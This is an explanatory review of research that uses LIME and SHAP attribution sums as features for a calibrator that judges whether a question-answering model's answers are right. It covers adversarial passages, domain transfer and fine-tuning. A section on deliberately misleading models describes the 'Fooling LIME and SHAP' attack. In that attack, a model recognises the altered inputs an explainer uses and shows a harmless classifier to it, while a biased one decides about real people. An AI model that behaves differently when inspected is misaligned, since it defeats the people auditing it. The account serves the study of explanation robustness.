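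The difference is larger for passages. With 200 tokens, inputs with 20 or fewer visible tokens get about 32% of SHAP's total weight over all partly masked inputs, compared with about 0.2% under LIME's default sampling and weighting. A text with 180 of its 200 tokens hidden usually contains no complete question or statement, so the model's output reveals little about how it handled the original. Ye and Durrett suggest this may be why SHAP features were slightly less useful than LIME features in their experiments. They note that SHAP's kernel works well for tabular data.

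### Token properties and feature sums

Raw attributions are unsuitable as calibrator features because texts differ in length and wording. The 40th token might be a name in one passage and a comma in another. Ye and Durrett therefore labeled each token with properties that mean the same thing in every text, then summed the attributions of all tokens that shared a property.

For question answering, the calibrator's features use two kinds of token property. The first is the segment that contains the token, which can be the question, the passage or the answer. The second combines the segment with the token's part of speech, as in "proper noun in the question". The parts of speech come from spaCy, a standard language processing library, and related tags, such as singular and plural nouns, are merged to leave 25. This gives 3 segments plus 3 × 25 combinations, or 78 properties.

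The feature for property $v$ is

$$F_v = \sum_{i\,:\,v \in V_i} \phi_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the set of properties of token $i$, so the feature is the total attribution of all tokens with property $v$. A proper noun in the question contributes to two features, one for the question as a whole and one for its proper nouns.

The complete feature set has three parts:

| Features | Number | Calibrators that use them |
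|---|---|---|
| Five highest answer probabilities, passage length, answer length | 7 | Kamath, BowProp, LimeCal, ShapCal |
| Number of tokens with each property | 78 | BowProp, LimeCal, ShapCal |
| Sum of attributions for each property | 78 | LimeCal, ShapCal |

LimeCal and ShapCal therefore have 163 features each. BowProp has 85 and the Kamath calibrator has 7.

The counts also help interpret the sums. A total of 0.3 for proper nouns could come from one important name or six minor ones, and the calibrator needs the count to distinguish these cases. Positive and negative attributions can still cancel out within a group, and no feature records how evenly the total is spread.

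Finally, Ye and Durrett train a random forest to predict whether each answer matches the reference. They chose the forest's settings by training on 400 examples and validating on 100. For LimeCal on SQuAD-Adv, they used 300 trees with a maximum depth of 20. The forest's score replaces MaxProb as the confidence measure.

### A worked example

Consider the question "Who founded Acme" and the passage "Lee founded Acme in Utah", which have eight tokens in total. The base model answers "Lee" with a probability of 0.90. All numbers in this example are invented. Here are five of the many possible masked versions:

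| Hidden tokens | Probability of "Lee" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| "Acme" in the question | 0.66 |
| "Acme" in both places | 0.52 |
| All except "Who" and "Lee" | 0.33 |
| All eight | 0.10 |

The model still has to choose a position in the passage when that position is masked, so "Lee" can have a probability of 0.10 with all the words hidden. In this simplified example, each hidden token lowers the probability by a fixed amount. The linear model can then fit every masked version exactly, so without a penalty both kernels give the same attributions. Hiding "Acme" in the question lowers the probability by 0.24, so its attribution is 0.24. Hiding the second "Acme" as well lowers the probability by another 0.14.

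Now suppose the passage is "Kim founded Apex in Utah" instead. The model answers "Kim", again with a probability of 0.90, but Kim founded a different company and the answer is wrong. The attributions in the two cases are:

| Segment | Part of speech | First text | Attribution | Second text | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Wh-word | Who | 0.08 | Who | 0.25 |
| Question | Verb | founded | 0.12 | founded | 0.14 |
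| Question | Proper noun | Acme | 0.24 | Acme | 0.03 |
| Answer | Proper noun | Lee | 0.15 | Kim | 0.15 |
| Passage | Verb | founded | 0.08 | founded | 0.20 |
| Passage | Proper noun | Acme | 0.14 | Apex | 0.01 |
| Passage | Preposition | in | 0.01 | in | 0.01 |
| Passage | Proper noun | Utah | −0.02 | Utah | 0.01 |

Each set of attributions adds up to 0.80, the difference between the probability with everything visible (0.90) and with everything hidden (0.10). Adding them up by property gives features such as these, with the answer token counted separately from the rest of the passage:

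| Property | Count, first and second text | Sum, first text | Sum, second text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token in the question | 3 and 3 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Proper noun in the question | 1 and 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Verb in the passage | 1 and 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Proper noun in the passage | 2 and 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Passage token that also occurs in the question | 2 and 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

If the other answer probabilities are also the same, MaxProb and the Kamath calibrator cannot separate the two answers. The attribution sums differ, though, because the company name in the question had almost no influence on the wrong answer. A random forest trained on enough similar cases could learn to lower its score when proper nouns in the question have a low total attribution.

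### The overlap property

Ye and Durrett used word overlap, the last row of the table, only for natural language inference, not for question answering. Earlier research had shown that words shared by the two input sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis, strongly affect natural language inference models.

For that task they labeled each token as overlapping or non-overlapping and combined that label with the token's segment and part of speech. Two segments, 25 parts of speech and two overlap labels give 100 combinations, and adding the two segments on their own makes 102 properties. The calibrator's 206 features are two class probabilities, 102 counts and 102 attribution sums.

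Overlap could also help with question answering. On QNLI, one of their inference datasets, which pairs SQuAD questions with sentences that may or may not contain the answer, LimeCal's most important feature was the attribution to overlapping nouns in the hypothesis. The simplest extension to question answering would divide the question and the passage into overlapping and non-overlapping tokens, adding four attribution sums and four counts.

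In the worked example, however, the overlap sums are almost equal (0.22 and 0.20), because the model relied heavily on the shared verb in the second text. The overlap count is more informative, and a program can compute it without attributions, so an overlap feature would need the same kind of control as the other properties.

### BowProp as a control

BowProp has every feature of LimeCal except the attribution sums. Its name refers to a "bag of words", a representation that records which words a text contains but not their order. BowProp is needed because parts of speech alone may predict errors. Questions with many names might be easier than questions with none, and a calibrator could learn this without information about how the model used the names. If LimeCal outperforms BowProp, its advantage must come from the attribution sums. Comparing LimeCal only with the Kamath calibrator would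 mix the effect of attributions with that of the 78 counts.

The two texts in the worked example have identical BowProp features, so that control would give both answers the same score, but an overlap count would separate them. Because BowProp has no overlap count for question answering, it cannot show whether simple word matching would provide some of the benefit of attributions. This matters most on SQuAD-Adv, where overlap helped to explain which attacks failed.

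BowProp also runs the base model only once per answer, while LimeCal uses another 2,048 runs. It would be useful to give the control one more feature, the answer's average probability over those masked runs, which measures how robust the answer is without assigning credit to any token. If the control then performed as well as LimeCal, the benefit would come from testing the model repeatedly, and the parts of speech would be unnecessary. This is a realistic possibility because the dropout version of the Kamath calibrator improved on the ordinary one by averaging 30 runs.

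### Whether attributions need to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A calibrator feature only has to help separate correct answers from wrong ones on new examples. The attribution sums reflect how the answer's probability changes when parts of the text are hidden. If these changes tend to differ between correct and wrong answers, the sums are useful even if the model never used the tokens the way the attributions suggest.

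A calibrator's success does not show that its attributions are faithful to the model, and it does not require them to describe the data correctly. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested LIME and SHAP on simulated data where they knew each feature's effect on the outcome. The attributions often had the wrong sign, even when the true relationship was linear and the model predicted well, and the problem grew with the number of features. Such errors are serious for a researcher who wants to learn about customers from a model of their behavior, but a calibrator is used to find cases where the model's behavior differs from the truth.

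Faithfulness still matters indirectly, because an unfaithful attribution may be related to correctness only by accident in the training data, and that relationship could disappear in a new domain.

Ye and colleagues observed that hiding part of a question often makes it nonsensical, and that it may then be unclear how a model should respond. In theory, SHAP avoids this by averaging the model's output over plausible replacements for the hidden features. Lundberg and Lee's practical version simplifies the averaging by assuming that features are independent, but words in a sentence depend strongly on each other. Using a mask token removes the need to choose replacements, but the attributions then partly measure how the model reacts to masks.

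**LIME's attributions vary somewhat between runs because it draws its masked inputs at random.** *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of the method, lists repeated runs, sampling and small changes to the input among the causes of unstable explanations. The problem probably grows with the length of the text. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's attributions settle around fixed values with enough samples, but the number that guarantees this grows with as much as the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words can multiply it by 512. This is a worst-case guarantee, and LIME may need far fewer samples in practice. But Ye and Durrett took only 2,048 samples for inputs that include a whole passage, while the standard software takes 5,000 by default.

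Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model can be built to mislead these methods by exploiting the difference between real and perturbed inputs.

#### Evidence on stability

Recent measurements of stability come mostly from outside language modeling. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured how consistent explanations were over repeated runs for models that predict the course of a process from a sequence of events. LIME was less stable on datasets with longer sequences, and stability correlated with average length more strongly for a neural network (−0.66) than for XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees (−0.16). SHAP ran out of memory in some settings.

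*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) is closer to calibration because it trains a detector on attributions. On synthetic data, the detector gave more stable results with SHAP than with LIME. Ye and Durrett found LIME slightly better for question answering. Both findings can be true because a noisier feature can still carry more information about errors.

*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) discusses studies that change a few words in a text to see whether LIME's explanation changes. Some of these studies may have underestimated LIME's stability, because its random sampling changes the explanation even when the text stays the same. A fair test therefore has to compare the effect of changing the text with the variation between runs on the same text.

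Large language models add another source of randomness if they sample their answers, a problem Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) analyzed in *llmSHAP*. Shapley values add up to the total change in output because each combination of visible features appears in the calculation once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the intermediate terms cancel. If the model samples a new output each time, the two results for the same combination can differ, and the attributions may not add up to that total.

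Naudot and colleagues restore the guarantee by storing the first result for each combination and reusing it. This makes the attributions consistent with each other within one calculation, but they are not repeatable because a new calculation would store different random outputs. Using exact answer probabilities from the model avoids this problem, though the random choice of masks still causes variation.

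A linear model may also be unable to describe a large language model at all. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes training simple substitutes that imitate the largest current models as difficult in practice. Attributions from a poorly fitting linear model could still be useful to a calibrator, but they would leave out more of the language model's behavior.

Random variation in the attributions adds noise to the calibrator's features. This should usually make them less predictive, so it is unlikely to explain an advantage on held-out test data. But if an answer's score is close to the threshold, the system could give the answer in one run and withhold it in the next. Summing attributions over a group of tokens may cancel some of the noise, and averaging several runs would reduce it further but require more computation.

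#### Deliberately misleading models

Slack and colleagues worked with tabular data about criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. They began with a classifier that made every decision on the basis of race or gender. They then trained a second classifier to recognize whether an input was real or had been altered by an explanation method. The combined system used the biased classifier for real inputs and a harmless one for altered inputs:

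$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased classifier and $\psi$ is the harmless one. LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs, so they mostly describe $\psi$, even though $f$ makes the decisions about real people.

When $\psi$ used one harmless feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every test case in two of the datasets and for 91% of cases in the third. The attack displaced the sensitive feature from first place in SHAP's ranking for 84% to 100% of cases. When $\psi$ used two features, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% and 71% on the two datasets tested. Slack and colleagues attribute this drop to the fact that SHAP's attributions must add up to the change in output, which tends to spread them over several features.

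The attack needs a reasonably accurate detector of altered inputs. LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 exceeded 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at an F1 of about 0.45, but more gradually. Text with a large share of mask tokens should be easy to detect, so a similar attack on a question answering model seems feasible, although Slack and colleagues did not try one.

The experiment proves that a model's behavior on masked inputs can be unrelated to its behavior on real ones. It does not show that LIME and SHAP are usually wrong about ordinary base models, which have no hidden second classifier. A calibrator trained on answers from a manipulated model would probably rely on the probabilities, because the attributions would be uninformative. The danger is greater if the provider changes the model after the calibrator is trained, because the attributions could then look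 normal but no longer have any connection to errors.

### Query cost and access

Computing features for the 500 training examples takes 1,024,000 runs of the base model, at 2,048 masked versions per answer. Each new answer needs another 2,048 runs before the system can decide whether to give it. For a 200-token input, this means processing about 410,000 input tokens per decision. MaxProb and the Kamath calibrator need only the original run. Ye and Durrett used about 512 runs per example for natural language inference, which has shorter inputs.

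Ye and Durrett acknowledge that the method requires a lot of computation and suggest that it suits users who pay for access to a model but not for each query. The masked runs are independent, so a user with enough hardware can process them in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Exact Shapley values would require far more model runs, because the number of combinations doubles with every token and exceeds a million at twenty tokens. Naudot and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer runs because it considers only combinations within a short window of neighboring features and leaves everything outside the window visible. With 200 tokens and windows of three, it needs at most 1,584 runs. But the attributions may not add up to the total change, and two features with the same role can receive different values. Short windows would also miss the connection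 between a name in the question and the same name far away in the passage. Treating whole sentences or phrases as single features also reduces the number of runs, but it prevents the calibrator from separating parts of speech within them.

Ye and Durrett call their method "black box" because it does not require the model's weights, but it does require probabilities. The Kamath features alone need the five most probable answers. The attributions also need the probability of one fixed answer under thousands of masked inputs. An interface to a model that generates text must therefore be able to score an answer that the user supplies. Returning only the probabilities of the generated tokens is not enough, because the model may generate a different answer when the input is masked.

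If an interface returns only text, the user can estimate the original answer's probability by generating many answers and counting how often it appears. Even a rough estimate, using 100 answers for each of the 2,048 masked inputs, would take 204,800 runs per question. Naudot and colleagues instead use embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to measure how similar the output for each masked input is to the output for the full input. This needs no probabilities and can work with one output per masked input. But it measures changes in the answer's wording or meaning rather than in the model's confidence, so a calibrator trained on one kind of attribution can't be expected to work with the other.

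## What attribution features gained on adversarial passages and new domains

Ye and Durrett's base model, RoBERTa, dates from 2019 and is far smaller than current language models. Its F1 was 92.2 on SQuAD but fell to 68.0 on SQuAD-Adv, 62.1 on TriviaQA (trivia questions with text from the web) and 66.3 on HotpotQA.

For each of these three datasets, they trained the calibrators on 500 labeled answers and tested them on the rest, so the datasets were new to the base model but not to the calibrators. The results are averages over 20 random splits.

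### Results on the three datasets

The table shows the coverage-F1 area for each method:

| Method | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Kamath | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| BowProp | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| LimeCal | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| ShapCal | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |

LimeCal did best on all three datasets, but comparing it only with MaxProb exaggerates the value of attributions, because LimeCal also has the Kamath features and the token counts. Its gain over MaxProb can be divided into three steps:

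| Added features | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other answer probabilities and lengths (MaxProb to Kamath) | +5.9 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| Token counts (Kamath to BowProp) | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Attribution sums (BowProp to LimeCal) | +6.5 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Total | +13.0 | +2.0 | +2.5 |

Attributions account for about half of the gain on SQuAD-Adv and TriviaQA, and about two thirds on HotpotQA. On every dataset, the gain over BowProp was at least four times its standard deviation across the 20 splits. The splits are not independent because they reuse the same questions, but the gains do not depend on a single favorable split.

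LimeCal's advantage over BowProp is much larger on SQuAD-Adv than on TriviaQA. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and answers the 250 it is most confident about. On SQuAD-Adv, the F1 lost to errors would equal about 43 completely wrong answers with BowProp and 19 with LimeCal. On TriviaQA, it would equal about 40 with BowProp and 37 with LimeCal, a small improvement for 2,048 extra runs of the base model per question.

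LimeCal also improved on BowProp more on SQuAD-Adv than on TriviaQA or HotpotQA when the calibrators made yes/no decisions about whether an answer was correct. The base model's answers on SQuAD-Adv exactly matched a reference 62.1% of the time, so a calibrator that called every answer correct would be right about that often. The Kamath calibrator was right 63.2% of the time, BowProp 63.6% and LimeCal 70.3%. On TriviaQA, BowProp was right 71.2% of the time and LimeCal 72.0%. On HotpotQA, the figures were 64.7% and 65.7%.

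### Why the adversarial gain was large

Abstaining based on MaxProb barely helped on SQuAD-Adv. Average F1 was 72.4 when the system answered the quarter of questions it was most confident about and 70.4 when it answered three quarters. LimeCal's F1 was 92.3 at 25% coverage, about equal to the base model's F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions, and 75.9 at 75% coverage.

One can compare the datasets more fairly by working out the lowest and highest areas that a useful confidence score could have. A random order gives an area equal to the F1 at full coverage. For a perfect order, assume that every answer is either completely right or completely wrong, with a share $p$ right. The average F1 is then 1 up to coverage $p$ and $p/c$ at any higher coverage $c$, which gives an area of

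$$A_{\max} = p + \int_p^1 \frac{p}{c}\,dc = p\,(1 - \ln p)$$

On the scale of 0 to 100, the range on SQuAD-Adv runs from 68.0 to 94.2. Partly correct answers make the true maximum slightly lower. The table shows how much of the range each method covered:

| Method | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 11% | 49% | 35% |
| LimeCal | 61% | 56% | 44% |

By this measure, LimeCal's large gain on adversarial questions came mostly from MaxProb doing badly on them, not from LimeCal being unusually good at judging the answers. On TriviaQA, MaxProb already covered almost half of the range.

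Attributions are well suited to detecting this kind of error. In Jia and Liang's question about an ABC division, the added sentence mentions NBC instead, so "ABC" probably contributes little if the model gives the fake answer. Its attribution should be higher if the model finds the true answer, because "ABC" helps locate the right part of the passage.

The features that the random forests relied on most are consistent with this explanation. Ye and Durrett list the top five for each dataset:

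| Rank | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attribution to proper nouns in the question | Answer probabilities | Answer probabilities |
| 2 | Attribution to verbs in the passage | Answer length | Attribution to the question |
| 3 | Answer probabilities | Attribution to proper nouns in the question | Attribution to wh-words in the question |
| 4 | Attribution to common nouns in the question | Attribution to wh-words in the question | Attribution to the passage |
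| 5 | Answer length | Attribution to the question | Attribution to proper nouns in the question |

SQuAD-Adv was the only one of the three where an attribution ranked above the probabilities. None of the lists includes a token count. However, the paper ranks the features without reporting how much each contributed, and some of them overlap. For example, the attribution to the whole question includes the attribution to its proper nouns. A forest can get much of the same information from either one, so their exact ranks mean little.

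Answer length is also in the list for SQuAD-Adv, perhaps because AddSent takes its fake answers from a small fixed set. If "Central Park" and a few similar phrases make up many of the wrong answers, their lengths could help a calibrator detect them. This might explain part of the Kamath calibrator's 5.9-point gain over MaxProb, although Ye and Durrett did not test it.

### Training and testing on the same attack

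The 500 training examples for SQuAD-Adv came from the same attack as the test examples. An operator with hundreds of labeled examples of an attack is in a much better position than one who meets it for the first time. Jia and Liang had shown that such training can be narrow. Their retrained model lost most of its improvement when they moved the added sentence and changed the fake answers.

LimeCal cannot learn that shortcut directly, because none of its features records where a word is in the passage. It could instead learn that low attribution to names means an error. That rule should also work if the added sentence comes first, but it might fail if that sentence keeps all the names and changes only the relationship between them. Ye and Durrett did not test a second attack.

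The objection does not explain the difference between LimeCal and BowProp, because both trained on the same adversarial examples. Attributions contained information that the counts lacked. It remains uncertain whether a calibrator can use that information on an attack it has not seen.

Work with other features gives reason for doubt. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, gave a calibrator the average of the base model's final hidden states over all the tokens in the question and passage. They trained one version on SQuAD-Adv and another on a mixture of six ordinary datasets that included SQuAD, then tested both on SQuAD-Adv. The table shows how often the calibrator correctly judged an answer:

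| Features | Trained on SQuAD-Adv | Trained on ordinary datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Kamath features, including dropout | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Hidden states | 61.1% | 53.2% |
| Hidden states and Kamath features | 61.4% | 53.8% |
| The same, plus hidden states for a paraphrased passage | 62.8% | 54.9% |

The hidden states raised accuracy by about nine points after training on adversarial examples, but by less than one point otherwise. A lack of data does not explain the smaller gain, because the ordinary training set had 6,000 examples and the adversarial set had about 800.

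The AddSent data also includes unaltered passages, which Ye and Durrett removed. If Zhang and colleagues kept them, part of the nine-point gain may have come just from recognizing which passages contained an extra sentence, since errors are more common on those.

*Using calibrator to improve robustness in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a calibrator that chooses between a model's candidate answers. Performance on adversarial data rose by 1% when the calibrator had trained only on ordinary data, and by more than 10% when its training data also included adversarial examples. Neither paper used attributions, so needing to train on the attack appears to be a general problem for calibrators.

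AddSent can produce several versions of the added sentence for one question, so the random splits might have put near-copies of a question in both the training and test sets. Ye and Durrett do not describe a step to prevent this. Near-copies probably explain little of LimeCal's lead, though, because BowProp's counts would also help to recognize a repeated question, and they added only 0.6 points to the Kamath features.

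### Moving a calibrator to another dataset

Ye and Durrett next trained calibrators on one dataset and tested them on another, so that the test dataset was out-of-domain for both the base model and the calibrator. This is closer to the situation of a user who has no labeled answers for the questions a system will receive. The coverage-F1 areas were:

| Calibrator trained on | Tested on | MaxProb | Kamath | BowProp | LimeCal |
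|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 70.5 | 67.1 | 69.3 |
| HotpotQA | SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| SQuAD-Adv | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 75.1 | 74.1 | 71.4 |

When transferred between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, LimeCal kept a gain of 1.2 or 1.3 points over MaxProb, about half or more of its gain when trained on data from the test dataset. It beat the Kamath calibrator by 0.3 points on HotpotQA and 0.9 on TriviaQA. The paper doesn't report how much these results vary, so the smaller difference may not be reliable.

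The lead over BowProp was larger, at 2.0 and 1.0 points. Token counts apparently transferred less well than attributions, and on HotpotQA they made the calibrator worse than MaxProb. This is plausibly because the typical number of names or verbs in a passage depends on its source, while a correct answer in either dataset should depend on the question's important words. The overlap between the two lists of important features supports this explanation.

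LimeCal did worse than both MaxProb and the Kamath calibrator in all four transfers involving SQuAD-Adv. When Ye and Durrett trained it on ordinary questions and tested it on SQuAD-Adv, its area was at most 1.3 points above the 68.0 of a random order. The attributions still contained the information that separated right from wrong adversarial answers so well, but a calibrator trained on TriviaQA or HotpotQA had not learned to use it.

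LimeCal also transferred poorly from SQuAD-Adv to HotpotQA, where its area was 4.3 points lower than MaxProb's, while the Kamath calibrator's was only 0.6 points lower. The forest had probably learned to give attributions to names more weight than probabilities, which works well on AddSent passages but poorly on HotpotQA, where the probabilities were the most important feature.

Calibrators that use only probabilities have similar problems. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) examines language models that answer mathematics questions and concludes that transfer depends on the combination of model and dataset at both the source and the target. Successful transfer between two datasets is therefore weak evidence that a calibrator will transfer to a third.

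### Mixed tests with SQuAD questions

LimeCal looked much more robust when half of the test questions came from SQuAD. In this experiment, which follows the design of Kamath and colleagues, Ye and Durrett trained each calibrator on 1,000 SQuAD questions and 1,000 questions from a second dataset. They then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and a third dataset:

| Second dataset in training | Other half of the test | MaxProb | Kamath | BowProp | LimeCal |
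|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | SQuAD-Adv | 85.0 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 90.9 |
| HotpotQA | SQuAD-Adv | 85.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 87.6 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| SQuAD-Adv | HotpotQA | 87.5 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 91.9 |

LimeCal had the largest area in every case. With TriviaQA as the second dataset, it scored 90.9 on the mix of SQuAD and SQuAD-Adv, 5.3 points more than the Kamath calibrator. But in the previous experiment, LimeCal trained on TriviaQA did worse than MaxProb on SQuAD-Adv.

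Differences in training data may explain part of the contrast. The mixed-test calibrators had four times as many examples, half of them from SQuAD. Adversarial passages are SQuAD passages with one extra sentence, so training on attributions for correct SQuAD answers gives a calibrator a useful reference point. The paper does not report whether the training and test sets shared any questions, so some SQuAD training questions may have reappeared in the test with a misleading sentence added.

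The tests also measured different abilities. On SQuAD-Adv alone, a calibrator has to separate right from wrong answers on adversarial passages. In the mixed test, it can also gain by ranking answers on ordinary SQuAD passages above those on adversarial ones, since the ordinary answers average 92.2 F1 and the adversarial ones 68.0. Ye and Durrett similarly attribute the Kamath calibrator's poor results to SQuAD and SQuAD-Adv being too alike for features such as passage length to distinguish them well.

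A calibrator could exceed the Kamath calibrator's area of 85.6 just by separating SQuAD answers from SQuAD-Adv answers. If it placed every SQuAD answer ahead of every SQuAD-Adv answer but ordered the answers within each half randomly, the average F1 would be 92.2 up to 50% coverage, then fall gradually to 80.1, for an area of 88.5. If the SQuAD answers were in perfect order and the adversarial ones still in random order, the area would be about 92.

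LimeCal's 90.9 and 91.7 both lie between these values, so it could have achieved them without being able to tell which adversarial answers were wrong. The mixed results would then be fully compatible with the failed transfers. This is an inference from the averages, and LimeCal may instead have learned something about adversarial errors from its SQuAD examples. Separate coverage-F1 curves for the two halves of the test would settle the question, but the paper reports only the combined area.

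When the training and test data both included SQuAD-Adv, LimeCal scored 94.5. Sorting by source alone cannot produce such a high score, so LimeCal must also have separated right from wrong adversarial answers. This agrees with its success on SQuAD-Adv in the main experiment.

Results from Kamath and colleagues support the idea that sorting questions by source partly improves scores on mixed tests. When their system answered as many questions as it could at 80% accuracy, SQuAD questions made up 62% of those it answered with MaxProb and 68% with the calibrator. But recognizing the source was not enough. With a classifier trained only to tell SQuAD questions from others, the system could answer 37.9% of questions at that accuracy, compared with 48.2% with MaxProb. A good calibrator for a mixed test also has to tell right answers from wrong ones within each source.

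The mixed test is often more realistic for a deployed system, but it is less suitable for judging protection against an attack. An attacker could send only misleading passages, and a calibrator that had learned only to rank ordinary passages first would not protect against them.

### Fine-tuning on the same 500 examples

Users who can retrain the base model can instead fine-tune it, or continue its training, on 500 labeled examples. Ye and Durrett did this with the SQuAD model and then used MaxProb as the confidence score. They also fine-tuned a RoBERTa model that had not been trained to answer questions.

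| Measure | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, SQuAD model | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| F1, SQuAD model after fine-tuning | 84.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 |
| Area, SQuAD model with LimeCal | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Area, fine-tuned SQuAD model with MaxProb | 92.7 | 77.6 | 82.5 |
| Area, RoBERTa trained only on the 500 examples | 41.1 | 37.6 | 67.0 |

The LimeCal figure for SQuAD-Adv comes from the main results. The paper's fine-tuning table gives 82.9 instead, with a calibrator accuracy of 69.3%. Both are ShapCal's figures in the main table, so they were probably copied by mistake. Fine-tuning scores far higher than LimeCal on SQuAD-Adv whichever figure is right.

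Fine-tuning changes the answers, so the areas depend on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of its confidence scores. On SQuAD-Adv, the fine-tuned model made fewer errors. MaxProb also became much more useful, covering about 58% of the possible range for the new answers, compared with 11% before. Fine-tuning had fixed most of the problem that LimeCal was designed to work around. The fine-tuned model had also trained on the same attack, so the objection to LimeCal's result applies here too.

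TriviaQA is the only dataset on which LimeCal did better than fine-tuning, by a small margin of 1.1 points. Fine-tuning raised answer F1 there by just 1.9 points and left MaxProb's share of the possible range almost unchanged. A calibrator can therefore sometimes be the better choice even for users who have access to the model's weights.

Kamath and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning was better on average than their calibrator when labeled examples from the test domain were available. The area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 16.35 for the fine-tuned model and 17.87 for the calibrator. The calibrator was more useful when the developer had only examples from a different domain.

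The same applies to LimeCal. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, the model's area on TriviaQA was 74.0, compared with 77.9 for the original model with a LimeCal calibrator trained on HotpotQA. In the opposite direction, the two methods were almost equal (77.2 and 77.0). On SQuAD-Adv, the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA had an area of 56.6, compared with 68.8 for the transferred LimeCal calibrator. Fine-tuning is therefore riskier when the new questions differ from the training questions, because it can make the answers themselves worse.

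Ye and Durrett did not train a calibrator for the fine-tuned models, so they could not measure whether attributions would still help after fine-tuning. Such a test would need separate examples for fine-tuning the model and training the calibrator, because a model is unusually accurate on the questions it was trained on.

### Results with fewer training examples

Because LimeCal has so many features, one might expect it to need more data than the Kamath calibrator. It nevertheless had the largest area with as few as 100 examples:

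| Dataset | Training examples | MaxProb | Kamath | BowProp | LimeCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 100 | 70.9 | 72.7 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| SQuAD-Adv | 300 | 70.9 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 82.7 |
| TriviaQA | 100 | 76.7 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| TriviaQA | 300 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 78.2 |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| HotpotQA | 300 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 77.7 |

With 100 examples, the Kamath calibrator and BowProp both did worse than MaxProb on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, while LimeCal beat MaxProb by only 0.5 and 0.8 points. LimeCal's lead over BowProp on these two datasets was the same with 100 examples as with 500. On SQuAD-Adv, its lead over BowProp grew from 3.7 to 6.5 points, and nearly all of that growth came by 300 examples.

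These results are slightly optimistic for anyone who has only 100 labeled answers, because Ye and Durrett chose the number and depth of the trees using 500 examples and kept those settings for the smaller training sets.

### Natural language inference

Ye and Durrett also tried the method on a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They tested it on QNLI and on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences have the same meaning. These tasks differ so much from MNLI that the base model was right only about 50% of the time on QNLI and 57% on MRPC, where always choosing the more common label would be right 50% and 65% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of each calibrator:

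| Method | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 50.5% | 57.0% |
| All class probabilities | 56.7% | 71.5% |
| BowProp | 74.0% | 71.8% |
| LimeCal | 75.0% | 73.6% |
| ShapCal | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Base model after fine-tuning | 80.7% | 79.1% |

Both tasks have only two possible answers, so identifying a wrong answer also reveals the right one, and predicting errors is the same as solving the task. On QNLI, BowProp raised accuracy by more than 17 points over the class probabilities just by counting types of words, including words that occurred in both sentences. The base model was no better than guessing, so the calibrator had largely learned to do the task itself.

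LIME attributions added one point on QNLI and 1.8 on MRPC, where the gain varied considerably between splits (standard deviation 1.3). ShapCal's gain on QNLI was 0.2 points, less than its standard deviation of 0.4. Without the comparison to BowProp, explanations would have appeared to improve accuracy on QNLI by 18 points. Calibrators trained on one of these tasks did not work on the other.

### A later test with other datasets and base models

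In *CATfOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) repeated the SHAP version of the experiment with their own RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD. They again used 500 training examples and added three datasets: Natural Questions (search queries), NewsQA (news articles) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). They left out LIME because it required too much computation, and even with SHAP each experiment took three to four days.

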